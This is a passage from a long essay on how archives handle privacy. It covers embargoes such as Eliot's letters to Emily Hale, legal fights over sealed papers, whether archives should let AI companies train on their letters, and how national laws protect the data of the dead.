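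The lifetime rule can also keep papers closed too long. If the boy died in 2020, the letter would stay closed for another 60 years unless someone told the archive. For British government records, the National Archives' *Principles for determining the access status of records on transfer* (2016) counts closure from the last date in a file rather than the date of each document, so the closure period starts even later. It also does not accept requests for permanent closure, because sensitivity fades with time.

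A letter that mentions five people has five possible opening dates, and a careful archive has to use the latest. Norfolk Record Office, a county archive in England, reminds its depositors that the person described may not be the donor and a single item can contain information about several people. The donor's permission is therefore not enough to release information about the boy.

### T. S. Eliot's letters to Emily Hale

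In 1956, Emily Hale, an American drama teacher, gave Princeton 1,131 letters that the poet T. S. Eliot had written to her since 1930. They had been in love for years, but when his first wife's death left him free to marry, he decided against it. Hale at first wanted the letters closed for 25 years after her death. The deed she signed that November kept them "completely closed to all readers" until 50 years after both she and Eliot had died. Princeton University Library's *Sealed Treasure* (2017) suggests that she changed the term to follow what she understood to be Eliot's wishes.

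Princeton's librarian, William Dix, thought the term too long because many of the scholars then studying Eliot would be dead before it ended. In *Emily Hale to T. S. Eliot*, Hale relayed the objection and proposed, as a compromise, that scholars be allowed to read the letters written since Eliot's Nobel Prize immediately, and the more personal earlier ones ten years after both she and Eliot had died. She asked again in September 1963, but Eliot refused both times.

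In a 1960 statement, published with Hale's account in *The Statements*, Eliot wrote that he had liked the idea of his letters to Hale becoming public fifty years after both of them had died. He was upset that she gave them away while they were alive. He arranged for the statement to come out with the letters, or sooner if anyone got to see them early. He also had a colleague, probably Peter du Sautoy, destroy her letters to him. Du Sautoy remembered burning a tin box of Eliot's papers in the furnace of his block of flats without examining them.

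Princeton kept the letters closed for the agreed term. Hale outlived Eliot and died on October 12, 1969, so the term ended in October 2019. The library opened the letters on January 2, 2020, after allowing time to catalogue them. Nobody had been allowed to read them for over sixty years. In January 2023, Eliot's estate published them online for free, according to Campion Hall, part of the University of Oxford.

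The embargo, often cited as a success, worked for Eliot's half of the correspondence but did not save Hale's, even though the same 50 years could have covered her letters too. It was also designed around the two correspondents. Eliot's first wife, Vivienne, had no say in it, although they discussed her illness and marriage, and a child mentioned in a 1950 letter could easily have been alive in 2020.

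### The Boston College interviews

Boston College made a similar promise to former members of republican and loyalist paramilitary groups in the Northern Ireland conflict, but could not keep it. Its Belfast Project recorded interviews with them between 2001 and 2006. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project, and Anthony McIntyre, a former IRA prisoner with a doctorate in history, interviewed the republicans. Although the interviews were made for an archive, they depended on the same kind of trust as private letters. The college told participants that their interviews would stay closed until they died unless they agreed to an earlier release.

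Two interviewees, the IRA commander Brendan Hughes and the loyalist politician David Ervine, had died by 2008, and Moloney used their interviews in his 2010 book *Voices from the Grave*. In 2011 the US government, at the UK's request under a treaty on criminal investigations, subpoenaed the interviews with Hughes and Dolours Price, another former IRA member. A second subpoena covered everything about Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten whom the IRA had abducted and killed in 1972.

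The college handed over Hughes's interviews because he was dead, but fought the rest of the demand. Moloney and McIntyre also went to court, arguing that disclosure would endanger the participants and damage academic research. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2012. The following year, the court ruled on the college's own appeal and reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11, because the others had too little to do with the killing. A prosecution based partly on the recordings failed in 2019, when a Belfast judge ruled them unreliable as evidence.

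Moloney's contract with the college promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, but the forms that participants signed left out this limit. Stating it would not have stopped a subpoena, because a contract between a donor and a library does not bind a criminal court. But participants could have decided what to say knowing the risk.

The case also shows a weakness in embargoes that end at the interviewee's death. When Hughes's interviews came out, they could still harm the people he had accused, even though they could no longer harm him.

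### The Tanton papers

John Tanton, who helped found several of the main groups campaigning for less immigration to the United States, gave 25 boxes of papers to the University of Michigan's Bentley Historical Library. Library Journal's *Attorney Sues for Access to Tanton Papers in Closed Archive* reported that fourteen are open and that the other eleven stay closed until April 6, 2035, under his agreement with the library.

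In December 2016, the immigration lawyer Hassan Ahmad requested the closed boxes under Michigan's Freedom of Information Act, arguing that they would help explain current immigration policy. The university refused, and he sued. The law covers any writing that a public body holds "in the performance of an official function". In 2019, a state appeals court ruled that collecting and preserving papers is an official function of a library, so the boxes were public records.

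The Michigan Supreme Court split evenly in *Hassan M. Ahmad v University of Michigan* (2021), which left that ruling in place. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, writing for the three justices who wanted to reverse it, pointed out that the law exists to show people how their government works. She argued that people could learn no more about that from sealed boxes nobody at the university had read than from a public library's copy of *Goodnight Moon*. She also quoted a legal scholar's remark that archivists "fear the smell of burnt letters," and expected donors to respond to the ruling by choosing private archives or destroying their papers.

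The university then relied on privacy, and lost again on February 12, 2026. Tanton had died in 2019, during the case, and the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the dead have no privacy rights under the records law. Under another Michigan statute, public libraries must respect the conditions attached to gifts. The court decided that this did not help the university either, because Tanton, not the legislature, had forbidden disclosure. One of the three judges agreed only because he was bound by the 2019 ruling, which he said was wrong.

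The court did protect some of the living. It upheld a lower court's order to release the papers with sensitive information about Tanton's patients, friends, family and correspondents blacked out. Although they had never signed the deed, as Tanton had, they received more protection than he did.

The judges also said that their decision did not affect the university's ability to accept gifts with restrictions. That is formally true, but a donor has little reason to value a restriction that any member of the public can get a court to override. The university had warned that disclosure would discourage donors. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the television journalist Mike Wallace had given papers on similar terms. Nobody has yet shown how many donors would change their minds. In May 2026, the university's request for a further appeal was before the state supreme court, according to Michigan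 News Source.

The 2026 opinion is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent, and Michigan's records law does not apply to private institutions such as Princeton. A donor who wants a long embargo should therefore ask whether the institution is public or private, as well as how long it promises to keep the papers closed.

### Access and people who never agreed

Under the Society of American Archivists' code of ethics, members should promote open access wherever they can but restrict collections where privacy requires it, particularly to protect people who had no voice in creating the papers, keeping them or making them public. The code does not specify which duty takes priority when they conflict.

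The argument for access is strongest when papers concern powerful people. Ahmad wanted to know how a small network had influenced national policy, but an embargo chosen by the network's founder would have kept the papers closed for 25 years. Access also matters for the history of poor and sick people, many of whom left no papers of their own and are known to historians only from what others wrote about them. If archives closed every such record indefinitely, those people would largely disappear from history.

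Heather MacNeil, a Canadian archival scholar, made the opposing case in *Without Consent*, her 1992 book about personal information in government archives. People gave that information to get a pension or medical treatment, not to help a historian, and archives can rarely trace them to ask permission. Someone else then has to weigh the value of the research against the intrusion. Sara Hodson, who looked after literary manuscripts at the Huntington Library in California, raised a similar problem with the papers of authors and celebrities. A novelist can negotiate with the library before selling an archive, but the friends whose letters are in it may not know about the sale.

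Archivists disagree about how hard to look for secrets that a donor has not pointed out. Some worry that an archivist who reads everything and removes whatever looks embarrassing becomes a censor. But leaving the job to the donor protects only the people the donor cares about. In the 1985 letter, neither the writer nor her friend had much reason to think about how the boy would feel at 57.

Embargoes are a reasonable compromise because most of these conflicts weaken as people die. They work less well when people lose something by waiting, as the Eliot scholars who died before 2020 did. Where the delay would be very long, the federal approach of admitting researchers under strict conditions seems better than either closing the papers or opening them to everyone. But this requires staff to check each project, and small archives often have very few.

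### What email changed

In December 1956, Princeton's curator of manuscripts counted Eliot's letters by hand. An email account, by comparison, may contain 100,000 messages. An archivist who spent only 30 seconds on each message would not notice much, and would still need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read them all.

Paper collections also tend to be one-sided, since people keep the letters they receive and send away the ones they write. An email account holds both sides of the correspondence, along with attachments, test results, passwords and messages from a child's school. A donor who picked letters from a drawer had at least looked at them, but someone who hands over an old laptop may have forgotten most of what is on it.

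Emory University in Atlanta acquired the novelist Salman Rushdie's archive in 2006, including several of his old Apple computers. Emory's staff copied the disks and withheld the files that Rushdie wanted kept private. When the archive opened in 2010, visitors to the reading room could use a simulation of one of the computers to see his open files much as he had seen them.

Stanford University's libraries developed ePADD, free software for email archives, to help with the screening. It picks out the names of people, places and organisations, and searches for patterns such as credit card and Social Security numbers. It also comes with editable word lists for subjects like health, money and family trouble. Archivists review the messages it finds and mark the ones to restrict. An archive can put an index of names online while keeping the full messages in its reading room.

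This kind of screening uses software on closed papers, but it resembles retrieval more than training. The program can run on a computer at the archive, and the messages stay under the archive's control.

Software saves archivists a great deal of time, but it does not remove the risk of releasing sensitive messages. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 messages are sensitive, and a program finds 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The archivist then reads 5,900 messages instead of 100,000, but 50 sensitive ones will reach readers unnoticed. These figures are invented, and real collections may be harder to screen because people seldom write about private matters in predictable words.

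The Community Archives and Heritage Group notes that in the UK, a community archive's loose, unindexed letters may fall outside data protection law, but scanning, indexing or cataloguing them can bring them within it. An archive that scans a box of letters to make them searchable may therefore take on new duties to living people.

Software is least useful for information that is harmless until someone combines it. It could easily flag the word "epilepsy" in the letter about the neighbor's son. But nothing in the soldier's letter or his wife's would trigger a flag, because the letters raise doubts about the couple's daughter's parentage only when someone compares the dates.

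## Should archives let AI train on papers that readers may see?

Once an embargo ends, any reader can ask for the letters, and many collections never had an embargo. A company may also want copies to train a model. UVA Library's *Joining Forces* reports that AI companies have begun approaching research libraries about their archival collections. Leo Lo, who heads the University of Virginia's library, says there that the companies ask for unpublished letters, among other material. Archivists disagree about whether an archive that lets the public read its papers should also let developers train AI on them.

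### The Virginia protocol

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) proposes rules that any archive can adopt. Its core rule, in short, is "No access without control." The rule covers irreversible models, from which nobody can later remove particular material. An archive should let a developer train such a model on its collections only if the developer shows that it can trace the model's outputs to individual items and credit them, and the archive has a contract that lets it stop further use.

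Lo borrows the principle from conservators, who avoid irreversible treatments. For example, they mend torn letters with a paste that later conservators can dissolve if the repair turns out to be a mistake.

| Proposed use of a collection of letters | Default under the protocol | If the archive changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| A search tool that finds letters and cites them | Permitted | It removes the letters or shuts down the tool |
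| A small model trained on the letters, run by the archive | Permitted | It deletes or retrains the model |
| A partner's model trained mainly on the letters | Permitted if the contract lets the archive have it destroyed | It orders the partner to destroy the model |
| A general-purpose commercial model | Refused | It could stop only new uses |

Lo calls the archive's power to withdraw its material a "Right to Stop". A partner who receives notice must keep the letters out of new training runs, stop testing models on them and remove them from search indexes. Lo accepts that a company is unlikely to destroy a large commercial model because one archive has withdrawn permission. Even with a well-drafted contract, every version the company had already trained on the letters would still be influenced by them, which is why the protocol's default is to refuse.

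The protocol applies to papers that the archive owns, including boxes that nobody has catalogued or scanned. It exempts public domain material unless a donor agreement, a community's customs or an ethical restriction limits its use. A developer could therefore train on a merchant's letters from 1790 if they came with no conditions, but the protocol would cover them if a descendant had restricted their use when donating them.

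A retrieval system should cite and link to the particular letter behind each answer. If it cannot, it should reply "Insufficient evidence in the retrieved archival sources to answer." Many archives list their papers only by box and folder. Lo (2026), in *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit*, would let staff and approved researchers use AI on such papers, but would make the public wait until the archive has described each item. That could take years for a large collection of letters.

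The toolkit also gives staff five questions for telling retrieval from training. If any answer is yes or unknown, they should treat the request as training. One question is whether the tool sends material to a server the archive does not control. A search tool that runs on a company's computers would therefore count as training even if the company promised never to train on the letters. This rule is cautious but reasonable where a provider's terms are unclear.

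The toolkit is less clear about embeddings, which many search tools use to match passages by meaning. It lists "embedding at scale" with training among the uses that need special review, although an archive could hardly build a modern retrieval system without it. Under the protocol itself, embeddings count as external use only if they leave the archive's control, which is the more workable rule.

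### What donors can sign

The protocol has two sample clauses for deeds of gift. In the standard one, the donor lets the archive use the papers in AI tools that it controls, such as search and transcription. The archive promises not to authorise training of general-purpose models that cannot trace their sources or are outside its control. Any wider training needs a separate written agreement.

The restrictive clause rules out training general-purpose models under any circumstances. Other AI uses, including retrieval, need written approval both from the archive and from the donor, the creator of the papers or a representative.

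After the donor dies, the restrictive clause could unintentionally keep her letters unsearchable long after anyone would object, because nobody can approve a search tool if the archive cannot find a representative. A donor who only wants to keep her letters out of commercial models is probably better off with the standard clause, though it would still allow a future general-purpose model if the model could trace its sources and the archive could control it. Neither clause gives any say to the other people who wrote the letters or appear in them.

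Most existing deeds do not mention AI. Lo advises archives to apply the protocol's restrictions to these collections as their own policy, and argues that this requires no new consent because the archive is withholding permission, not claiming a new right. Some old deeds allow use for "any educational purpose", which a company might read as permission to train. The toolkit tells staff to send such deeds to a lawyer and refuse training in the meantime. That advice seems right, because a donor who signed in 1975 cannot have meant to permit something that did not exist.

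### The Statement of Shared Practice

A company that approaches many libraries knows what terms each has accepted, while each library sees only its own offer. To reduce this disadvantage, Lo coordinated the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), a voluntary agreement for institutions with unique collections. Those that sign commit themselves to:

1. classify each request as retrieval, fine-tuning, general model training or evaluation;
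2. negotiate money for digitisation separately from the right to train;
3. find out whether the system can trace its outputs to their sources, and whether the institution could remove its material;
4. prefer retrieval, with the material under their own control;
5. presume against broad commercial training where tracing and control are unrealistic;
6. record the requests they receive, and the general terms offered, in a confidential shared ledger.

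UVA Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* names twelve founding signatories, all university libraries in the United States: Virginia, Duke, Florida State, Northwestern, Oklahoma State, Rice, Tulane, Florida, Rochester, Wisconsin-Madison, Washington University in St. Louis and Wayne State. They signed the statement but not the protocol, so a donor to Duke cannot assume Duke follows Virginia's rules.

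The statement is not a contract. A library can leave at any time, and can still approve any request. The ledger leaves out prices, probably because price agreements between institutions could raise antitrust problems. The commitments run for twelve months from April 3, 2026, and lapse unless the signatories renew them. They do not apply to older digitisation contracts, some of which may let the scanning company keep copies.

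The second commitment may be the most useful. Few archives can afford to scan their letters, so a company's offer to do it for free is tempting. But if the same contract lets the company train on the letters, the archive has made a permanent concession to clear a backlog.

### Is training a form of access?

Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, a US nonprofit that wants authors' work to reach more readers, attacked the protocol in March 2026. The group's *Library and Archives 101* opens with a mock quiz about how a library should respond to a patron who wants to use an item. The right answer is to lend it. In the wrong answers, the library demands credit for any later use, allows only uses that its leaders find ethical, or makes the patron promise to forget everything if the library later objects.

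Hansen accepts that archives should restrict some material. He has advised on collections so sensitive that letting people see them could put someone in physical danger. But he argues that archives have traditionally restricted particular papers because of an identifiable harm. The Virginia protocol restricts whole collections because of the technology someone wants to use, so a 1950 letter about the price of hay is treated the same as one about a child's illness.

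Lo (2026) responded to this kind of criticism in April, arguing in *Memory Without Origin* that it applies the wrong test. When a reader asks to see a letter, the archive should normally agree unless it can point to a specific harm. But the archive needs a positive reason to do something permanent with a collection, such as disposing of it or returning it to the community it came from. Lo classes training with these permanent acts of stewardship because no later archivist can undo it.

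Giving access is harder to separate from irreversible acts than Lo suggests. A biographer cannot unread a letter, and as Hansen points out, no archive demands the right to "decommission" a published book that used its papers. An archive also can't recall the copies people make of a letter it puts online, yet Lo says the public can download the material without restriction. An archive that has published a letter this way has already accepted much of the risk that Lo wants to avoid.

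The public-domain exception raises a similar difficulty. If training is wrong because nobody can reverse it, the merchant's letters from 1790 should have the same protection as letters from 1950. Hansen welcomes the exception but finds it hard to explain, since copyright is not the protocol's main concern and archives seldom hold it. The best explanation is that irreversibility matters when someone might have a reason to reverse the decision. Anyone is unlikely to have such a reason for a letter that no promise covers and that mentions nobody alive.

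Lo's argument is therefore strongest for papers that came with promises. An archive that refuses a company this year can change its mind next year, which it can't do after agreeing. Waiting has drawbacks, such as lost funding for scanning and models with less information about the past, but breaking a promise to a dead donor makes living donors trust the archive less. *Memory Without Origin* limits the argument to sensitive collections and those that carry obligations to donors or communities.

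Hansen's argument is strongest for old and harmless letters, because a ban on training on them protects nobody in particular. Other librarians have looked for a middle position. In *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*, a mailing-list discussion among people who work with digital collections, Padilla (2026) finds Hansen more convincing but would still restrict training on Indigenous data and oral histories.

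Hansen's alternative also depends on archivists finding the sensitive items first. In a large email archive, screening software will miss some of them. When a relative complains, the archive can withdraw a message from a search tool but not from a trained model. Restricting individual letters therefore works better as a safeguard when AI retrieves the papers than when it trains on them.

### Tracing a source inside a model

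The sharpest disagreement is over requiring developers to trace a model's outputs to particular papers. Researchers have methods for estimating how much one training document influenced an answer, but these give probabilities rather than a reference that a historian could look up. In the Authors Alliance essay, Hansen argues that nobody can meet this requirement, and perhaps nobody ever will, so imposing it amounts to banning training. He doesn't object to requiring citations from retrieval systems, which can provide them.

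Lo largely concedes that developers cannot reliably trace an answer back through a model's weights to a particular letter, although they can log which papers went into training. Lo still thinks the standard should be higher than current technology can satisfy, because the decision to allow training is permanent. If no developer can meet that standard, Lo thinks archives should decline, and considers this the intended result.

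Both therefore agree that for now the condition rules out general-purpose training. It would be clearer to state the ban explicitly and justify it by saying that training is irreversible, so that donors could see what the archive was promising them.

Tracing an answer to its source also does little to protect privacy. It helps historians judge whether the answer is true and lets a community see that a company has used its records. But if a letter describes a woman's miscarriage, a model that cites the collection, box and page exposes her more convincingly than one that repeats the story without a source. The power to withdraw letters matters more to the people in them.

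By April, Lo was describing the core rule as "no access without accountability" and had renamed the institutional control pillar "institutional stewardship". The new wording answers Hansen's complaint that libraries should not try to control knowledge. It changes little for a company that wants to train a large commercial model, because archives that follow the protocol would still refuse by default.

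### Leaving misuse to later law

Hansen would deal with misuse after it happens. An archive may fear that someone will use its recorded interviews to make deepfakes, but laws on fraud, defamation and the commercial use of a person's likeness already cover much of this, and they hold the person who did the harm responsible. The archivist does not have to guess what each reader intends, just as libraries do not turn away students who might plagiarise.

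There are also practical reasons for this approach. To exclude companies, an archive would have to identify all its online readers and find out what they want. Graduate students, unlike large developers, don't have lawyers to negotiate access. Hansen also worries that the protocol lets archives seek a share of the revenue from commercial uses. An archive that hopes to sell access has a reason to keep its letters off the open web, where anyone could read them for free.

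But Hansen's example concerns recordings of living people, and relying on later law works best when someone is alive to use it and can find out what happened. A dead letter writer cannot sue, and her relatives may have no claim of their own. They would also have trouble finding out that a company had trained on her letters. Even if they won, a court could award them money much more easily than it could get the letters removed from the model.

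Restrictions are also hard to enforce. The KB, the national library of the Netherlands, lets both companies and the developers of GPT-NL, a government-backed language model, use its public-domain material, but it lets neither use the copyrighted newspapers on its website. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, explained this in the discussion that Padilla began, correcting Hansen's earlier statement that the KB gave GPT-NL material it denied to companies. Claeyssens also said there are signs that large companies copied some of the newspapers anyway. GPT-NL's developers got less material because they asked for permission first.

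This supports Hansen's prediction that restrictions will mostly hold back people who follow rules. But Claeyssens concluded that ordinary readers could lose the newspapers too. Publishers let the KB put them online for private reading and research, but not for AI training, and may withdraw their permission if companies ignore those terms.

Lo admits that an archive cannot stop researchers from uploading its publicly available scans to ChatGPT, and advises staff to warn them that OpenAI may train on what they upload. A ban on training is therefore most useful for letters that are open in the reading room but not yet online.

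### Practical obscurity

Those letters have long had another protection, not written into any deed of gift, that lawyers call practical obscurity. Anyone may see the information, but it is so hard to find that few people do. The term became well known through a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked for a man's criminal record, which the FBI had compiled from police and court files. Much of the information was already public, but the Court ruled against them because it saw a great difference between records scattered through local offices and a computerised summary in one place.

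A reader looking for a remark about a neighbor in a collection of family letters has to know that the collection exists, travel to the archive, register, ask for the right box and then read the letters. Reading 2,000 letters at three minutes each takes 100 hours. A biographer might spend that long, but a curious acquaintance or an employer checking on a job applicant almost certainly would not. Either could find the remark in less than a minute with a retrieval system on the archive's website.

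The effort of visiting an archive keeps people out according to their time and money, whatever their reasons for going. A newspaper looking for a scandal can pay someone to sit in the reading room, while a granddaughter on another continent who only wants to learn about her grandmother may never get there. So the loss of practical obscurity helps many people whom nobody meant to exclude.

It also reveals a weakness in the Virginia protocol, which sorts uses by whether an archive can undo them. Retrieval does well on that test because an archive can remove a letter from the index, but removal doesn't help once someone has read the letter. Retrieval also removes the effort that used to protect the letters. The protocol forbids profiling and harassment, and requires archives to handle sensitive papers under their existing policies. But archivists often wrote those policies for readers who had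 to open the boxes themselves, so they may not protect letters in a search tool that anyone can use.

In the Authors Alliance essay, Hansen accepts that AI has changed the risk and that archives should reassess their digital collections, partly because AI tools might identify people whose names an archive has removed. Retrieval makes such identification easy. Hansen prefers to judge the material and not the technology, and that approach therefore supports reviewing letters again before an archive makes them searchable, even if it opened them long ago.

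There are good arguments against new limits. The donor agreed to open the papers, and a historian who could read them last year should not lose access because search has improved. Reviewing everything again would take staff time that small archives don't have. Archivists also can't tell from the wording of a search whether the person is tracing a lost relative or stalking someone.

Archives can meet most of these objections by limiting the search tool while leaving the papers open. For letters that may mention living people, an archive could offer full retrieval in its reading room, or online to registered readers, and only a catalogue on its public website. Once everyone in the letters has probably died, the archive could open the search to the public. Registration involves some of the monitoring that Hansen dislikes, but archives already ask reading-room visitors who they are.

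Ingrid Mason, who works with Australian museum and audiovisual collections, complained in the discussion with Padilla that such arrangements get little attention. Researchers who handle sensitive data have used them for years. Mason mentions the Five Safes, a framework for judging a project's risks, including who will use the data and where. One survey of religious practices went online only in a form too general to identify anyone. An archive could similarly show that a collection has forty letters about illness without revealing who was ill.

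### Oxford and OpenAI

The best-documented agreement of this kind is between OpenAI and the University of Oxford, whose main research library is the Bodleian. On March 4, 2025, Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education* announced a five-year partnership that included a pilot project to digitise public-domain material. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI gave $50 million that year to a group of research institutions that included Oxford. OpenAI also approached the Boston Public Library, which insisted that anything it digitised should be open to everyone.

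According to The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026), The Guardian reported in September 2026 that internal documents showed OpenAI had put the scanned texts into its training set. The original announcement had not explicitly mentioned this use. Some staff, including members of the Bodleian's governance committee, worried about the library's reputation. A paper on the website of the European national libraries' association, CENL (2026), had already warned libraries about "library-washing" and raised the question of what they may lose, and technology companies may gain, when heritage collections become associated with generative AI.

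Oxford denied hiding the arrangement. A spokesperson said that the material was modest in scale and out of copyright, that OpenAI's rights were not exclusive, and that the Bodleian would start publishing the scans online within months. An OpenAI spokesperson said that a technology with more than a billion users should reflect different cultures and histories.

The texts were mainly academic. Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* lists about 125,000 images of European and American doctoral theses, 429,000 files of catalogue cards, and thousands of books from a storage facility in Swindon. The announcement dates the theses from 1498 to 1884, but the project page dates them to the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. DoNews' *牛津大学允许OpenAI用博德利图书馆典籍训练AI模型*, a news summary written by an AI model, adds 10,000 ballads from the sixteenth century, but it gives 125,000 as the number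 of theses instead of images, so it is weak evidence.

None of these descriptions mentions letters, but they do not completely rule them out, because the project also tested ways to scan microfilm, which libraries often use to copy manuscripts. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on anyone's private correspondence from the Bodleian.

Oxford's reply therefore works well for the theses. Their authors wrote them for examiners and other scholars, and the Virginia protocol would not cover them if they are in the public domain and came with no conditions. The reply would be much weaker for letters, because a letter can be out of copyright and still contain something the writer told one friend in confidence or an archive promised to protect.

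The agreement illustrates why Lo wants libraries to negotiate scanning and training separately. OpenAI paid for the scanning, and readers of the announcement would have seen the agreement as a way to put rare texts online. Someone who had given letters to the Bodleian could not have learned from the announcement that scanned material might also be used to train AI.

On September 29, three days after The News International's report, Bodleian Libraries (2026) issued an AI policy with eight principles. The policy followed a long consultation, so it was not simply a response to the news. Bodleian Libraries' *AI And Open Collections* describes how the work began with a survey of what other libraries and publishers were doing. The policy commits staff to seek "a proportionate balance" between openness and the expectations of authors, depositors and others. Staff must also tell people clearly how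 they may use the library's collections, which would have helped in 2025.

The policy leaves the procedures to separate guidance. A balancing approach can adapt to different collections, as Hansen would want, but it gives depositors less certainty than Virginia's clauses. A family about to hand over a grandfather's letters would be better off with a sentence about AI training in the agreement.

Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes another Oxford project, a one-year effort that began in September 2026 to train the university's own language model on texts it has digitised over several decades. The researchers intend to publish the model, the code and the training data, so scholars could check which texts went into it, which they cannot do with OpenAI's models. But Oxford will not be able to recall the model once other people have downloaded it. Virginia's protocol would allow a small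 model like this only while the library could still shut it down. This hardly matters for published scholarly texts, but if the researchers wanted to include private letters, they would have to choose between letting everyone inspect the model and keeping the power to withdraw it.

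## Does privacy law protect the dead?

An archive's policy on AI binds only that archive and the people who sign contracts with it. A privacy statute could bind every company that holds a dead person's messages, but most privacy statutes protect only the living. Some countries make exceptions, which differ in who can enforce them, how long they last and what they protect against. Living people also have rights in many of the letters the dead leave behind, and those rights often restrain AI developers more than any the law grants the dead.

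### The gap in European law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and object to some uses of it. Recital 27, part of the preamble, excludes "the personal data of deceased persons" and leaves member states free to make their own rules. Recitals are not binding in themselves, as ISW Legal's *Recital 27* explains, but regulators follow this one. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes a typical request in *Case Studies Access Request Complaints*, from someone whose parents were dead and who wanted the medical records of a sibling who had died in infancy. The commission answered that the GDPR did not apply, though whoever held the records might choose to release them.

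The GDPR normally requires an organisation to have a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. The exclusion also removes this requirement for letters that concern only dead people. The same applies to archives. The recital on archiving repeats the exclusion, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 158 UK GDPR* shows, so an archive has duties under the regulation only for records about living people.

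The gap will affect more data every year. CNIL (2026), France's data protection authority, cites an Oxford prediction that dead people's Facebook accounts will outnumber those of the living by 2070. CNIL's October 2025 report, *Our Data After Us*, says that eleven member states have passed rules on dead people's data since the GDPR took effect. In 2020, almost half the population of the European Economic Area already lived in countries with some direct protection, according to Erdos's *Dead Ringers?* (2020).

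### Instructions, relatives and deadlines

In France, Article 85 of the data protection act, reproduced in AFCDP's *Protection des données personnelles Tome 3*, lets anyone leave instructions for how organisations should store, delete and disclose their data after their death. General instructions cover all of a person's data. Specific instructions go to one company, such as an email provider, and accepting that company's terms of use is not enough to create them. CNIL's English report mistakenly states the opposite. The company cannot use its terms to remove these powers. If the dead person named nobody to carry out the instructions, the heirs can do it.

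The article doesn't mention AI, but someone could instruct a chatbot provider to delete every conversation, or tell an heir to object to training. General instructions are harder to leave because the government never published the decrees that would set up the official register (Chatellier, 2025, *Post-mortem data*). People have to leave these instructions with a notary instead.

If the deceased left no instructions, French heirs can close accounts and object to further use of the data. An heir could plausibly rely on this to stop a company from training on a dead user's chats. Heirs can also retrieve family memories, which include photographs and writings, according to the government website Service-Public.fr. The law therefore helps both a daughter who wants to keep her father's messages away from AI and a son who wants to build a griefbot from them. If they disagree, a court decides.

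Italy lets more people exercise a dead person's GDPR rights. Its privacy code, in the official text published by the Italian regulator, Garante Privacy, allows this for anyone who has an interest of their own, acts as the dead person's agent, or has family reasons that deserve protection. The rights include deletion and objection, and the code sets no time limit on using them.

Italians can forbid the use of these rights for online services by giving the company a specific written statement. But a woman who forbids all of them in order to keep her relatives out of her inbox would also prevent those relatives from objecting if the provider trained AI on her mail. The code would let her forbid access alone and leave the right to object in place, but she would have to know that.

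Spain has a similar system. Relatives and heirs can ask to access, correct or delete a dead person's data unless that person expressly forbade it, and even then heirs can get information about the estate. CNIL reports that Spaniards can also name an institution to receive their data, which might suit a writer who would rather entrust it to a library than to her children.

Denmark applies the GDPR to people for ten years after they die. This protects more than a list of relatives' rights does, because a company must have a legal ground for using the data even if no relative complains. Of these approaches, only Denmark's clearly covers a company that secretly trains on the letters of someone with no surviving family.

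In Estonia, a person's consent stays valid for ten years after death, or twenty if they died as a minor, unless they decided otherwise, according to White & Case's *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*. The University of Tartu advises its staff that data protection principles continue to apply during this period, and that successors can give or withdraw consent. If a user agreed to AI training and died a week later, the company could keep relying on that agreement until a successor withdrew it.

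In Hungary, others can exercise a dead person's data rights only within five years of the death. Someone the person authorised in a formal declaration can exercise most GDPR rights. Without a declaration, a close relative can have data corrected or object to its use, but can demand deletion only if the use was already unlawful during the person's life or its purpose ended with the death.

These periods are short compared with an archive's embargo. A Danish woman's letters lose their GDPR protection ten years after her death, though a library might keep them closed for another forty. From the eleventh year on, a developer can train on them.

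Few people seem to use these rights so far. In 2024 CNIL received a few calls a month about dead people's data, mostly from relatives who wanted to close a social media account or have a press article removed from search results.

### Dignity in Germany and confidence in Britain

Germany has no statute on dead people's data, but its courts protect their personality. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, first recognised a general right of personality in 1954, after a newspaper abridged a lawyer's letter demanding a correction and printed it among its readers' letters. Conti, in *Post-Mortem Data Protection in the Digital Age*, traces German burial law to this right and to the constitutional guarantee of human dignity. Under that law, the dead person's wishes come first, and close relatives decide if the person left none.

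The leading German case on legal protection after death concerned *Mephisto*, a novel by Klaus Mann whose main character resembles the actor Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died, his adopted son sued to stop the novel's publication. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court left the ban in place. It held that only the living have the right to develop their personality, but that the state must still protect a dead person's dignity. The civil courts had already said that this protection weakens as memories of the person fade.

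Relatives can ask a German court to stop a serious distortion of a dead person's life, but they usually cannot win compensation for it. The former chancellor Helmut Kohl sued over a book that quoted his confidential conversations, and died in 2017 while the case was under way. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that his widow had not inherited his claim for compensation.

A griefbot that portrayed a dead woman praising politics she had detested might violate her dignity under these rules. Only training a model on her correspondence would be much less likely to do so, if the model never revealed or distorted anything she wrote.

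In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 defines personal data as information about a living individual. A duty of confidence, which binds someone who receives information on the understanding that it will stay private, may continue after the person it protects has died. In 2007 a tribunal considered a mother's request for her dead daughter's hospital records. It decided that the hospital's duty had survived the daughter's death, and that the daughter's personal representative, who handles the estate, could enforce it.

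Doctors owe unusually strict duties, so this does not prove that a friend who received confidential letters owes a duty to the writer's estate. If the friend does owe one, a company that took the letters knowing they were confidential might owe one too. The estate would still have to show that training was a misuse, which would be difficult if nothing in the letters was ever disclosed.

### The American patchwork

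American courts have long held that privacy ends with death. In 1895, New York's highest court ruled that a Mrs. Schuyler's right of privacy, if she had one, ended when she died. Judges reasoned that privacy law protects feelings and that the dead have none, which is close to Epicurus's argument. The Michigan court that ordered the release of John Tanton's papers in 2026 applied the same rule. But the legal scholars Anita Allen and Jennifer Rothman show in *Postmortem Privacy* that courts and legislatures have departed from the rule many times, with little consistency.

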